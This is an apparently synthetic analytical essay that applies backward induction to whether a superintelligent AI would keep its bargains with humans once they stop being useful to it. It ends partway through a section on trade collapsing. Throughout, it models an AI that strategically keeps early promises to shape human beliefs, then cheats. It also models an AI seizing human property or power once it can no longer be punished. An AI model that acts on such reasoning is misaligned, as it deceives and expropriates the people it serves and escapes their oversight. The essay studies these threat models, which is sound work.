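# The last-round problem: can a superintelligence's bargains with humans hold if humans will foreseeably stop being useful to it?

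## Why does a known last round undo the rounds before it?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. Such an AI might keep its promises to humans because cheating them would cost it their future business. That reason disappears in the last round of trade, after which humans have nothing more to offer. If everyone knows which round is the last, the reason may fail in every earlier round as well.

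A simple promise game shows why. Suppose an AI and the humans who trade with it will meet for exactly three rounds, and both sides know this. In each round, humans first decide whether to rely on a promise the AI has made. If they don't, both sides get zero. If they do, the AI decides whether to keep the promise. If it keeps the promise, humans gain b and the AI gains v. If it breaks the promise, humans lose L and the AI gains v + g, where g is the extra gain from cheating. Let b = 2, L = 6, v = 4 and g = 2. Three kept promises would then bring humans 6 and the AI 12, so both sides would prefer this arrangement to no trade.

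It still fails, and the failure begins in round 3. If humans rely on the AI in that round, it gains 4 by keeping its promise or 6 by breaking it. There is no round 4 in which anyone could punish it, so it breaks the promise. Humans can predict this, so they stay away and get zero rather than lose 6. The first two rounds don't affect this reasoning, because an AI that has kept every promise faces the same choice between 4 and 6 as an AI that has cheated twice.

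In round 2, keeping its promise can't win the AI any trust in round 3, because humans will stay away then whatever happens now. The AI therefore compares 4 + 0 for keeping the promise with 6 + 0 for breaking it, and would break it. Humans foresee this and stay away in round 2 as well. The same reasoning applies in round 1, where the AI compares 4 + 0 + 0 with 6 + 0 + 0. Neither side relies on the other in any round, and both get nothing.

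Backward induction means solving a game from its last move to its first. Game theorists call the collapse it produces here unraveling. The same result holds for any fixed number of rounds, not just three. Write W(k) for what the AI earns from the last k rounds, and suppose that W(k−1) is zero no matter what has happened before. With k rounds to go, the AI earns v + δW(k−1) if it keeps its promise and v + g + δW(k−1) if it breaks it, where δ, the discount factor, is how much a payoff one round later is worth now. The δ terms cancel and g is positive, so the AI would break its promise. Humans therefore stay away, and W(k) is zero too. W(0) is zero because no rounds remain, so W(k) is zero for every k.

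A million rounds with v at 1,000 and g at one cent unravel exactly as three rounds do. Most people expect a long and profitable future to outweigh a small temptation, and in a game that never ends it can. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) gives the standard result that the threat of lost future business sustains cooperation when players are patient enough. In the finite game, humans won't trust the AI in later rounds whether or not it cheats now, so they can't threaten to withdraw that trust. The future is the same either way, so it cancels out of the AI's decision no matter how long it is.

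### Twenty towns and one shop

The best-known version of the argument concerns a threat where the AI's case concerns a promise. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, told it as a story about a shop, and he published the full analysis in 1978. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town one local competitor may open a rival shop, and the competitors decide in a fixed order, each knowing everything that happened before. If a competitor enters, the chain store either accommodates it or starts a price war. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, gives the payoffs for one town:

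| What happens in the town | Competitor gets | Chain store gets |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Competitor enters, store accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, store fights | 0 | 0 |

In town 20, the store has no later competitor to deter, so it accommodates and earns 2 rather than fighting and earning 0. The competitor knows this and enters. In town 19, a price war would cost the store 2 and deter nobody, since the last competitor will enter regardless, so the store accommodates there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to town 1. All 20 competitors enter and the store earns 40. It would have earned 100 if they had believed its threat of a price war and stayed out.

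A real store might not follow the "rational" policy of accommodating every entrant. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, imagines a store that fights the first seven. Competitor 8 must then decide whether to trust a proof that the store will accommodate or its record of seven price wars in a row. If that record keeps competitors 8 to 16 out, the store earns 5 in each of those nine towns. Its total of 45, with four towns still to come, is already more than the 40 it would have earned by accommodating everyone.

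Selten held that only the induction was correct as game theory, and that nobody could logically confine it to the last few towns. Yet he would have chosen deterrence if he were playing the store, and he had yet to meet anyone who would act on the induction, as he reported in a passage that *Isomorphic Strategy Spaces in Game Theory* (2013) reproduces. He found that mathematically trained people accept the logic, but "they refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior", as Kaneko and Ishikawa quote him in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (2023). Howard Raiffa had seen much the same in informal experiments around 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. Selten never claimed to have found a mistake in the proof. He attributed the disagreement to the limits of human rationality and proposed a theory in which people make decisions on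 three levels of reasoning. If those limits are what keep people from acting on the induction, his explanation gives no reason to expect the same of a player without them.

The AI's promise is also harder to save than the store's threat, because the store never has to carry out its threat if nobody tests it. The chain-store game therefore has a second, weaker solution, in which the store would always fight and nobody ever enters. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by switching strategy alone. Rasmussen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, rules it out only by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player would gain by switching strategy at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Trockel restores deterrence by having the store choose its response before it learns whether the competitor has entered, which he argues describes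 the story equally well. "Stay out, fight" then becomes a legitimate equilibrium of the game in a single town.

None of this works for a promise. The AI gives up g each time humans rely on it and it keeps its promise, so if it had to settle its conduct in advance, it would choose to cheat. Even under the weaker Nash concept, humans never rely on the AI. If they did, then in the last round in which they relied on it, nothing it did could reduce later trust, so it would break its promise, and humans would have done better to stay away. Rasmussen shows that in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose between cooperating and defecting, mutual defection in every round is likewise the only Nash outcome.

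### What has to be true for the unraveling to start

The proof depends on three conditions: the number of rounds is finite, it is common knowledge which round is last, and the one-round game has a single equilibrium. Common knowledge means that each side knows which round is last, knows that the other knows, and so on.

The second condition is stronger than it sounds. Suppose both sides know that round 3 is the last, but humans believe that the AI hasn't noticed. They may then trust it in round 3, expecting it to protect a future that it knows doesn't exist. Private knowledge of the end is enough for the AI to cheat. It takes shared knowledge to make humans stay away beforehand. (The proof also assumes that everyone knows everyone's payoffs. Doubt about what the AI really wants removes that assumption and changes the game.)

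The first condition, a finite horizon, is sufficient for unraveling but not always necessary. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, studies two players who share a resource until one or both of them grab it, which ends the relationship. Suppose a player who grabs alone gets 50 and leaves the other 10, while two who grab at once get 20 each. Sharing pays each player 29 in the first round, and that payoff halves every round after, forever. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, sharing forever is worth about 52.7 to each player, more than the 50 from grabbing alone at the start. Seven's theorem nevertheless implies that both grab in round 1 and get 20. The game has no last round, but the income from sharing eventually becomes trivial next to the prize. Each player would grab by then, and each wants to grab before the other, so the grabbing moves earlier and earlier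 until it reaches the first round. This reasoning relies on both players being able to grab and fearing that the other will do it first. Humans facing a superintelligence may have nothing to grab, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

The third condition leaves the most room for cooperation. Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna showed in 1985 that when a one-round game has several equilibria, and players do better in some than in others, repeating the game a finite number of times can support cooperation that no single round could. Players can sustain this cooperation by letting earlier conduct decide which equilibrium they use at the end.

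Suppose there are two rounds, and humans and the AI have one more option, a guarded deal, which is a modest joint project with enough checks that neither side gains by cheating. Both choose at the same time. Each cell shows the humans' payoff and then the AI's.

| | AI keeps its promise | AI joins a guarded deal | AI breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans rely on the promise** | 2, 4 | 0, 0 | −6, 6 |
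| **Humans offer a guarded deal** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | −1, 0 |
| **Humans withdraw** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Trust is still not an equilibrium of the single round, because the AI gets 6 by cheating and only 4 by keeping its word. But the last round now has two equilibria. In one, both sides take the guarded deal (1, 3). In the other, humans withdraw, and the AI would cheat them if they didn't (0, 0). Humans can therefore announce that they will rely on the AI in round 1, then offer the guarded deal in round 2 if it kept its word and withdraw if it didn't. The AI keeps its promise, because doing so earns it 4 + 3 and cheating earns it 6 + 0. With discounting, this holds as long as δ is at least two thirds. Neither side has to bluff, because both outcomes in round 2 are equilibria. Rasmussen describes the same device for games that repeat forever, with the good equilibrium as the reward and the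 bad one as a self-enforcing punishment.

Unlike most of the alternatives, this escape works whether both sides reason flawlessly or only one does. It has two weaknesses. First, humans must still have something in round 2 that the AI wants and can't take. If they had become useless by then, the 3 would become a zero, and the AI would again be comparing 4 with 6. Second, carrying out the threat would hurt humans too. After a betrayal, they would get 1 from the guarded deal and 0 from withdrawing, so they would do better to forgive. An AI that argues much better than they do might well talk them into it, and if it expects to, the threat won't deter it in round 1.

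### Can a player refute the induction by cooperating?

The objections so far change the game but leave the logic of backward induction intact. Another set of objections is to the logic itself, which prescribes moves at points in the game that, by the same logic, no player will ever reach. This raises the question of what a player should think if she does reach one.

The usual test case is the centipede game, introduced by Rosenthal. Two players take turns, and each can stop or pass. Passing increases the total payoff, but a player who passes does worse than by stopping if the other player stops on the next move. Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, use a version with three moves. Ann can stop at once, which gives her 2 and Bob 0. If she passes, Bob can stop, which gives Ann 1 and him 3. If he passes too, Ann can either stop, which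 gives her 4 and Bob 2, or pass, which gives her 3 and Bob 5. By backward induction, Ann would stop at the last move, so Bob would stop before her, and so Ann stops at once.

But suppose Ann passes. Bob's only reason to stop was that he expected Ann to do what induction prescribes, and she has just shown that she doesn't. If he now thinks the probability that she will pass again is at least one third, passing is at least as good for him as stopping. And if Ann thought the probability that he would react that way was at least one third, her opening move was sensible. Asheim and Brunnschweiler report that Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden made this argument in 1989 for the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player might cooperate early to signal a willingness to keep cooperating, and the other might respond in kind for a while.

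Rosenthal had gone further, with an example in which very little doubt is enough. He assumed that players usually pick the better option but make more mistakes when the difference is small. At the last move, they then have a 10 percent chance of passing, which is the worse option. That raises the value of passing one move earlier to 7.3, against 8 for stopping. Because these values are so close, the chance of a pass there is 22 percent. One move before that, it is about 36 percent. The chance keeps rising as we reason backward, and passing becomes certain well before we reach the start. He thought the same would happen in the chain-store game, with most competitors staying out.

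Robert Aumann defended the induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), which proved that if all players' rationality is common knowledge at the start of a game in which everyone sees every move, play follows the backward-induction path. Critics objected to the proof's use of what players *would* do at points they never reach. In *On the Centipede Game* (1998), Aumann avoided that step for the centipede game by assuming only that players choose rationally wherever play actually goes, and that this is common knowledge at the outset. If the last point that play could reach came after the opening move, the player who moved just before it would have known that the game would stop at the next step, and would have earned more by stopping first. Continuing would therefore have been irrational, which contradicts the assumption, so play must end at the opening move.

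The argument seems valid, but its conclusion depends on what the players know. "Knowledge" in Aumann's proof means absolute certainty, and he warns that even a belief held with probability 1 is not enough. Ken Binmore, who had questioned the principle in 1987, maintained that rational players need not return to their backward-induction strategies once somebody has departed from the path. His claim is compatible with Aumann's proof, because it concerns what to do after the premise has visibly failed, while the proof covers play when the premise holds. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, similarly found that Aumann and Robert Stalnaker, who had proved the apparent opposite, are each right on suitable assumptions, because they read the phrase "if the player were to reach this point" differently. Whether the premise ever describes real players remains in dispute.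 Critics have called the assumptions behind the induction "quite implausible, if not incoherent", in the words of Rabinowicz (2000), in *Backward induction in games*.

The premise looks especially shaky between humans and a superintelligence, because humans can hardly be certain how such a mind reasons. A surprising kept promise could therefore change their expectations, but it would have to change them a lot. With L = 6 and b = 2, humans should rely on the AI only if they think the chance of a kept promise is at least L/(b + L), or 75 percent. Rosenthal's 10 percent chance of a slip at the final move is far below that, and a very good reasoner should be especially unlikely to slip.

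The other reading of the surprise, that the AI is signalling, still holds if the AI is more capable than humans, but its advantage works against them. An AI that understands humans well knows how keeping an early promise will change their beliefs, so it can keep promises to produce that change and choose when to stop. The debate about premises doesn't matter in the final round, because the AI can see that a payoff of 6 is better than 4 without a theory of anyone's rationality.

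Asheim and Brunnschweiler add that Bob learns something from Ann's surprising opening move only because she will move again. If a third player with identical payoffs made her last move instead, and Bob treated the two players' choices as independent, he would learn nothing from Ann's opening move about what comes later, and the backward induction would still hold. Similarly, if humans dealt with a newly trained system in every round, and it shared only its predecessor's incentives, the old system's good behavior would be no evidence about the new one.

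In *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Lindgren and Verendel (2013) simulated players that don't reason at all, with strategies spreading according to how well they score. When the population contained only conditional cooperators, each set to begin defecting at some fixed round, defection from the start was stable, provided mutations were rare. Lindgren and Verendel then added "convincers", which cooperate for two rounds no matter what, and "followers", which open with a defection but cooperate if invited to. Defection throughout was still the only equilibrium outcome, yet over a large part of the range of payoffs the population never settled there. Instead, it cycled through different mixes of strategies, even when mutations were very rare. So the surprise objection has some force beyond abstract argument. The simulated players are simple, though, and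 none of them can study the others and compute the best round in which to turn on them.

### Players who leave money on the table, or lose count

The unraveling argument assumes that the AI will cheat in the last round to gain g, however little that adds to its average payoff per round. In 1980 Roy Radner asked what happens if players are content with a strategy whose average payoff per round is within some small amount ε of the best. Suppose humans rely on the AI until it first breaks a promise and never again after that. The AI's best plan is then to keep its promises until the last round and cheat there, which earns it g more than never cheating. That gain averages 0.67 a round over three rounds but 0.02 over a hundred, and an AI that ignores a difference of 0.02 will keep every promise.

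If the AI reassesses as the end approaches, cooperation becomes harder to sustain. With k rounds left, the extra g from cheating averages g/k per round, so cheating begins to look worthwhile once k falls below g/ε. Earlier in the game, g/k is still below ε, so cheating doesn't look worthwhile even if there is no later trust to lose. Lengthening the game therefore adds good rounds without increasing the number of bad ones near the end.

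The AI must be the one with this tolerance, however, and the tolerance must cover whatever is at stake. If the AI could take everything humans own in the last round, the prize would be G instead of the modest g, and G/k might never be small. There is also no obvious reason why a stronger reasoner should be more tolerant. People ignore tiny gains partly because looking for them takes effort, and that effort shrinks as ability grows.

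Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation in every round of the prisoner's dilemma can be an equilibrium when both players are machines with too little memory (too few internal states) to count the rounds. In the promise game, a machine needs n states to behave for n − 1 rounds and cheat in round n, because its input, humans relying on it, is the same every round. A machine with fewer states that cheats at all must do so by round n − 1, which gains it g and loses it at least one round's v. With g at 2 and v at 4, the loss exceeds the gain, so the machine does best never to cheat.

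This is ingenious and irrelevant to a superintelligence, which can count. Keeping track of a million rounds takes 20 bits.

Cooperation holds up better than one might guess when only the humans are limited in their reasoning, which is the realistic case. Kaneko and Ishikawa model players who can't compare payoffs that are close together and who carry on as before unless something clearly tells them to stop. When both players have high cognitive ability, their theory agrees with backward induction. When at least one has low ability, the centipede game tends to run nearly to its end. Similarly, in the promise game, if humans don't do the induction and rely on the AI until it first lets them down, an AI that reasons perfectly will keep its promises in every round but the last, because this earns it 4 + 4 + 6 = 14 over three rounds, compared with 6 for cheating at once.

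Under this bargain, humans gain b in every round except the last, when they lose L. Over three rounds that comes to 2 + 2 − 6 = −2, which is worse than never trusting the AI. They break even at four rounds and come out ahead only in longer games. If L stands for something like the loss of everything, perhaps no number of rounds is enough. Rasmussen describes a similar outcome for the prisoner's dilemma when players commit to strategies one after the other. In one possible equilibrium, the first player commits to cooperating until betrayed, and the second cooperates until the final round and then defects. The first player accepts this because trying to get out earlier would make the second defect earlier.

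Because of that last clause, the induction applies again. Humans who see the final betrayal coming would like to leave one round before it, and an AI that expects them to leave will cheat one round before that. Lindgren and Verendel note that no fixed rule for when to stop cooperating can be optimal, since stopping one round sooner always beats it. This kind of cooperation depends on human naivety, and each improvement in human foresight shortens it, as long as the AI knows about the improvement.

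### One rule for every round

Seven's paper of September 2026 also contains a new proposal for rescuing cooperation, which he calls simple Nash equilibrium. He applies it to a prisoner's dilemma that lasts H periods. Two cooperators get R each and two defectors get P each. A lone defector gets T, the "temptation", while the victim gets S, and T > R > P > S. The reference strategy is Grim: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. Seven shows that full cooperation, with both players following Grim throughout, is an equilibrium in his sense exactly when

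(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R).

In standard theory, a strategy can prescribe a different action at every point of the game, so a player can choose to cooperate until the last period and then defect, which starts the unraveling. Seven's players instead each pick a single probability of following Grim and must apply it at every point. A player who wants to defect a little more in the last period therefore has to defect a little more in every period.

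The inequality follows from that restriction. Take a player who follows Grim with a probability just below 1. The rare lapse is about equally likely to fall in any of the H periods, so an average of (H − 1)/2 periods remain after it. The player gains T − R once by lapsing, then loses R − P in each remaining period. Lapsing therefore brings no net gain on average if (H − 1)(R − P)/2 is at least T − R, and doubling both sides gives the inequality. With Seven's payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, three periods are enough.

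By the same reasoning, the AI in the promise game would keep its word whenever (H − 1)v ≥ 2g. With the figures used here, this condition holds from two rounds on. If one breach were worth an extra 40 to the AI, the relationship would have to last at least 21 rounds.

This restriction may describe people reasonably well, since they do live by rules of thumb, and Seven sees it as consistent with the cooperation that experimenters find. But using it as a reason to trust a superintelligence is circular, because full cooperation is an equilibrium here only because the players can't treat the last round differently, and an able reasoner can. The restriction could still matter if engineers built the system to follow one policy in every round and humans could verify that it did. Safety would then depend on the design and the verification, since the AI's self-interest would give it no reason to cooperate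 in the last round.

Some decision theorists think a good enough reasoner would adopt such a policy unprompted. The Alignment Forum's *Prisoner's Dilemma* page traces the idea to Douglas Hofstadter, who argued that two rational agents in the same position must reach the same conclusion, and should therefore pick the option that is best when both pick it. Logical decision theory generalizes this: an agent should decide as if it were choosing the output of its own decision procedure, wherever that procedure is running. The argument is strong for two copies of one program, but it depends on the players being alike, and here one reasons far better than the other. The AI has little reason to think that humans are running a procedure like its own. The two also face different choices in the promise game, because only the AI has a promise to break.

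## Will humans stop being useful at a date anyone can foresee?

Unraveling starts from a last round that both sides can identify. When an AI trades with humans, the last round comes when humans have nothing left that the AI wants, so v, the AI's gain from a kept promise, is zero. No contract or calendar sets that date, and it might never come.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue, because steady trade would make peace with humans worth more to an AI than attacking them. They concede in a footnote that this result requires a game without a predetermined number of rounds. They find that assumption plausible partly because human work may stay valuable to AIs for a very long time, even after AIs do every job better.

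### What humans have to sell

Humans own land, mines, power stations and chips. An AI that could make better use of these would have a reason to buy them, and both sides would gain. But humans can sell a mine only once, so this trade ends when the AI owns everything it can put to better use. Leasing would make the trade last longer. In episode 44 of the AXRP podcast, Salib told the host, Daniel Filan, that humans might sell an AI time on a cluster of chips in return for a cure for one kind of cancer, and they could sell time on the same chips again the next year. The AI would keep renting until it could build its own chips cheaply. But the AI could also take anything humans lease to it, so the same chips add to both v and G, what the AI gains by ending the relationship.

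Humans can also offer legal and political cooperation, such as enforceable contracts or permission to build a data center. This is worth something to the AI as long as human courts and officials control things it needs. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) finds that the threat of punishment would stop an AI from stealing only if humans would lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it. Suppose they would lose 10 from a theft and 4 from punishing it. The AI foresees that they would punish, so it trades instead. If the AI grows strong enough to raise the loss from punishing to 12, humans would tolerate the theft, so the AI steals. It switches from trading to stealing all at once when that loss passes 10, even if its strength has grown smoothly.

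A human agreement not to resist is worth as much to the AI as the losses it would otherwise suffer in a fight. Salib accepts that these losses could shrink to almost nothing, and he told Filan that his model of conflict leaves out an AI so strong that humans could do it little harm. He and Goldstein mention one way to keep the losses high, a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources the AI values if it seized power. Such a system works only if the AI can't disarm it first.

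That leaves labor, which Salib and Goldstein consider indispensable in the long run. If human work became worthless, they write, the AI's best strategy would again be to seize what humans own. For a while, humans may keep an absolute advantage in some jobs, meaning they can do them at lower cost than an AI. Human hands may be better than robots at delicate tasks, and training data for some kinds of work may be hard to get. AIs trained on human writing might also prefer that humans do certain things, though Salib and Goldstein call this speculative. They expect humans to lose their absolute advantage eventually, so their long-run argument rests on comparative advantage.

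### The lawyer and the tax preparer

A person has a comparative advantage in producing something if they give up less to produce it than someone else would. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, and Betty, who would prepare Alice's tax return in one hour for $300. Alice could do it herself in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she hires Betty and comes out $200 ahead. Betty has the comparative advantage in tax returns even though Alice is twice as fast at them.

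Betty's job depends on how well Alice's other work pays. If Alice could bill only $500 an hour, doing the return herself would cost her $250, and Betty would lose a customer without having become any worse at her job.

An AI can copy itself, so its time isn't scarce the way Alice's is. But each copy needs chips and electricity, and Salib and Goldstein expect the AI to run short of one of them. It then matters whether humans use up the same resource. People need energy to stay alive, but they don't need AI chips.

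Their example is maintenance work on the AI's servers. Some invented numbers illustrate how much the choice between a robot and a human worker depends on which resource is scarce. Suppose the AI needs 10 chip-hours and 5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to do one shift with a robot, while keeping a human worker alive for the day takes 20 kWh, including the energy used to grow her food. The last two columns show how much the AI gives up in each case, in units of whatever it values.

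| What is scarce | Value of a chip-hour | Value of a kWh | Cost of using the robot | Cost of the worker's energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3 | 0.1 | 30.5 | 2 |
| Energy | 0.1 | 3 | 16 | 60 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2 |

When chips are scarce, any wage between 2 and 30.5 leaves both the AI and the worker better off. When energy is scarce, keeping the worker alive costs 60, and her work saves the AI only 16. The energy she lives on would run the robot for four shifts. An AI in that position would want to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark", as Salib and Goldstein put it.

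The last row shows why they add a second condition, that an extra unit of the scarce resource must stay valuable to the AI. They imagine an AI that wants to find prime numbers. There are infinitely many, so it always has a use for another chip. If an AI could finish its task, it would have chips to spare, and the robot would be cheaper than the worker.

Salib and Goldstein seem to overstate their case when they say that human comparative advantage doesn't run out however capable the AI becomes. Suppose chips are still scarce, at 3 per chip-hour, but better software cuts the robot's shift from 10 chip-hours to half of one. The robot then costs 2, the same as the worker, and the AI no longer gains by hiring her. A more capable AI may also find better uses for chips, which would raise the value of a chip-hour and help the worker. Their argument doesn't show which effect would be larger.

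The same uncertainty applies to Thompson's more hopeful scenarios. He argues that an AI too strong for anyone to punish would still tax humans rather than ruin them, because it would benefit from what they produce in future. In a footnote, he explains that it wouldn't produce everything itself because its processing power might be better used to design nanomachines than to make zinc.

### Work that doesn't pay enough to live on

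Even where comparative advantage survives, it doesn't guarantee a living wage. In the energy shortage, the AI would still pay up to 16 for a shift if it didn't have to keep the worker alive. That buys her about 5 kWh, roughly a quarter of what she needs. If she owned solar panels, she might take the job and both sides would gain, but without some other income she would starve. *on comparative advantage and agi* uses horses as an example. People still keep some for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car, and no economic law ensures enough jobs for humans or keeps their pay above any given level.

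In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse, perhaps to below subsistence. They point out that the human workforce grows slowly, while an AI workforce could quickly reach trillions of digital workers and robots. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible.

Adding many workers lowers wages if something else that production needs, such as land or energy, can't grow to match. Without such a limit, the extra workers don't lower wages, because they also produce more and can build more equipment. Suppose that output on a fixed amount of land is the square root of the number of workers, human or artificial. A hundred workers produce 10, and one more adds about 0.05. Ten thousand workers produce 100, and one more adds about 0.005. Output has risen tenfold, but the wage, if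 it matches what one more worker adds, has fallen to a tenth of what it was. The output that isn't paid in wages goes to whoever owns the land.

That is why Barnett and colleagues can predict both collapsing wages and great prosperity. They expect people to live on investments, rent and government transfers, much as Qatar's citizens live well in a country where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce. This may be a good answer to poverty, but it makes the last-round problem worse. When people live on property and do no useful work, v is low and G is high. Their income lasts only as long as the AI respects their ownership, and needing their work no longer gives the AI a reason to respect it.

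In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a less bleak result for wages. He models a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with enough computing power, or compute. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy might be a bottleneck, and live performance might be supplementary. Compute keeps growing while the number of people doesn't, so leaving any bottleneck to humans alone would eventually hold back the rest of the economy. The economy therefore automates all bottleneck work.

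Restrepo argues that this is consistent with comparative advantage, because trade theory predicts only that at least one side will specialize, not that both AIs and humans will. When one side is very large, it produces both kinds of goods and its costs set the price. People can keep doing bottleneck work alongside the machines, but they can earn no more than it would cost to do the same work with compute.

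If each unit of compute produces 2 units of output, and replacing a worker takes 5 units of compute, her wage settles at 10 units of output. A hundred such workers produce as much as 500 units of compute, so in an economy with 500 units of compute they earn half of all income. When compute reaches 49,500 units, they earn 1 percent, although each still gets 10. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second, and that the world's computers might eventually do 10^54. Even at 10^18 each, 8 billion people would then supply less than one part in 10^26 of the total, and half the workforce could stop working with little effect on the economy.

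A positive wage also protects workers less than it seems to, because v is the AI's gain from hiring a person after paying her. If she earns what it would cost to replace her with compute, the AI is no better off for employing her. An AI without competitors could pay less and keep the difference, which would be worse for workers but give the AI more reason to keep them around. Restrepo finds that supplementary work done only by humans pays less than replacing them would cost, so such work is a partial exception.

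Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If they did, some people could work as they did before AGI and produce more than they were earning. This assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the old way of working also needs land or energy, those people must compete with the AGI economy for it, and Restrepo says the argument then fails. He expects the damage to be limited, because AGI would help expand the supply of both. So his disagreement with Barnett and colleagues about wages depends largely on whether humans and AIs will compete for something scarce that humans need, which also decided the server example.

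### From 2.5 percent to 41.3 percent in thirteen months

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) may be the best evidence on how fast AI is catching up with human workers. It tested AI agents on 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compared the AI's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects. Many failures were crude, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

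By July 2026 the best score was about 16 percent. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 percent for Anthropic's model Fable 5, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1. Part of the improvement came from better software around the models. In November the best score reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's model page *Claude Fable 5.2*, which lists 17.9 percent for the previous version.

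Whether the score will ever reach 100 percent depends on how one extends the trend. At the pace of July to November, it would get there around August 2027. But progress on a test often slows near the top. If the ratio of successes to failures instead keeps growing at its average rate since October 2025, the score would reach 99 percent around the middle of 2028 and never quite get to 100. Both projections are reasonable guesses.

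Even a perfect score wouldn't mark the last round. The index leaves out physical work, teamwork and work that involves dealing with the client, so an AI that passed every project might still do worse than humans at other remote jobs, as Mazeika and colleagues note. (Humans may not keep their advantage in physical work for long. On a simulated robotics test, Anthropic lists 64.9 percent for Fable 5.2 and 27.6 percent for its predecessor.) More importantly, the score shows only whether an AI can do a job. An AI that can do a job might still hire a human, just as Alice might hire someone to do taxes she could do herself, depending on what else it could do with the chips. A companion measure comes closer by tracking how far the total cost of the projects falls when each goes to the cheapest acceptable worker, human or AI. But it reflects what AI costs today's customers, not what a chip-hour would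 be worth to a superintelligence.

The scores make it harder to count on new jobs. When calculating machines replaced human calculators, those people could retrain for work the machines couldn't do. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work would probably have the general skills to do tomorrow's as well. The rapid rise in scores is therefore good evidence that humans' absolute advantage in computer work could vanish within years, but much weaker evidence about when v would reach zero.

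### A sharp end, a fade or no end

Human usefulness could follow three paths. In a sharp end, v holds up and then drops to zero in a single round. In a fade, v keeps shrinking, but no round is clearly the last. With no end, v stays above some positive minimum forever. The table gives an example of each, with v starting at 4.

| Path | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
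| Sharp end after round 20 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Fade of 10 percent a round | 4 | 1.55 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| No end | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Human usefulness could end suddenly with the sale of the last useful resource, or when the AI becomes too strong to punish. The value of human labor could also drop suddenly. Restrepo describes a transition in which compute is plentiful but missing algorithms hold automation back. Each breakthrough then automates a task at once, and when the last task that needs a particular skill is automated, the wage for that skill drops abruptly to the cost of replacing it with compute. But a sudden end isn't necessarily foreseeable. Such a transition is uncertain as well as abrupt, so it needn't set off the unraveling.

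If compute is the bottleneck instead, the change is gradual, and Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout. Even then, v can fall relative to G, because AI makes the land and companies that people own more valuable while the AI gains less and less from human work. A gradual decline has no last round, but cooperation can still fail, as Seven's example of a shared income that halves every round showed.

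Humans can stay useful forever only if the AI is always short of something that humans don't use up, and always wants more of it. The prime-hunting AI meets this condition as long as chips are its only shortage. It's hard to be confident that this would last, because an AI that keeps adding chips needs more and more electricity to run them, and humans use electricity too.

A fade in the value of labor relative to what humans own seems the most likely of the three, though one of the sudden losses could cut it short. A last round whose date everyone knows in advance seems the least likely. Salib and Goldstein report that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects AGI before 2029, while a survey of thousands of AI researchers put the chance at 50 percent by 2047. According to Thompson, the date on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2043 to 2033 in about five years. These are also forecasts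 of when AI will match humans, and trade could continue long after that.

The AI may be much less uncertain about the date than the forecasters are. It would know how many chips it would need to replace a human worker and what else those chips could be doing, so it could foresee the end of human usefulness while humans still disagreed about when it would come.

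## Would cooperation collapse today, or only at the end?

An AI that foresees that humans will stop being useful may still want to trade with them until then. Whether trade lasts that long depends on what humans can do in advance. If they can protect themselves by refusing to deal with the AI, trade collapses today. If they have no way to protect themselves, trade lasts until the AI no longer gains by waiting. If humans could still win a fight, they may have a reason to start one early.

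### Humans who can walk away

In the promise game, the AI can cheat only humans who rely on it. They lose nothing by staying out, so they stay out of any round in which they expect a betrayal. By backward induction, they stay out of every round.

This can happen even if human usefulness fades and no round is the last. Suppose v starts at 4 and falls by 10 percent a round, with g = 2 and δ = 0.99. In any round, all future trade is worth about 8.2 times that round's v. From round 28 on, this is less than 2, so the AI would gain by cheating even if staying honest would win it human trust forever. Humans therefore refuse to trade from round 28 on, which makes round 27 the last possible round of trade, and the unraveling starts from there. It starts only because g stays the same while v falls. If g shrank as fast as v, future trade would always be worth about 16 times g, and the AI would have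 reason to stay honest.

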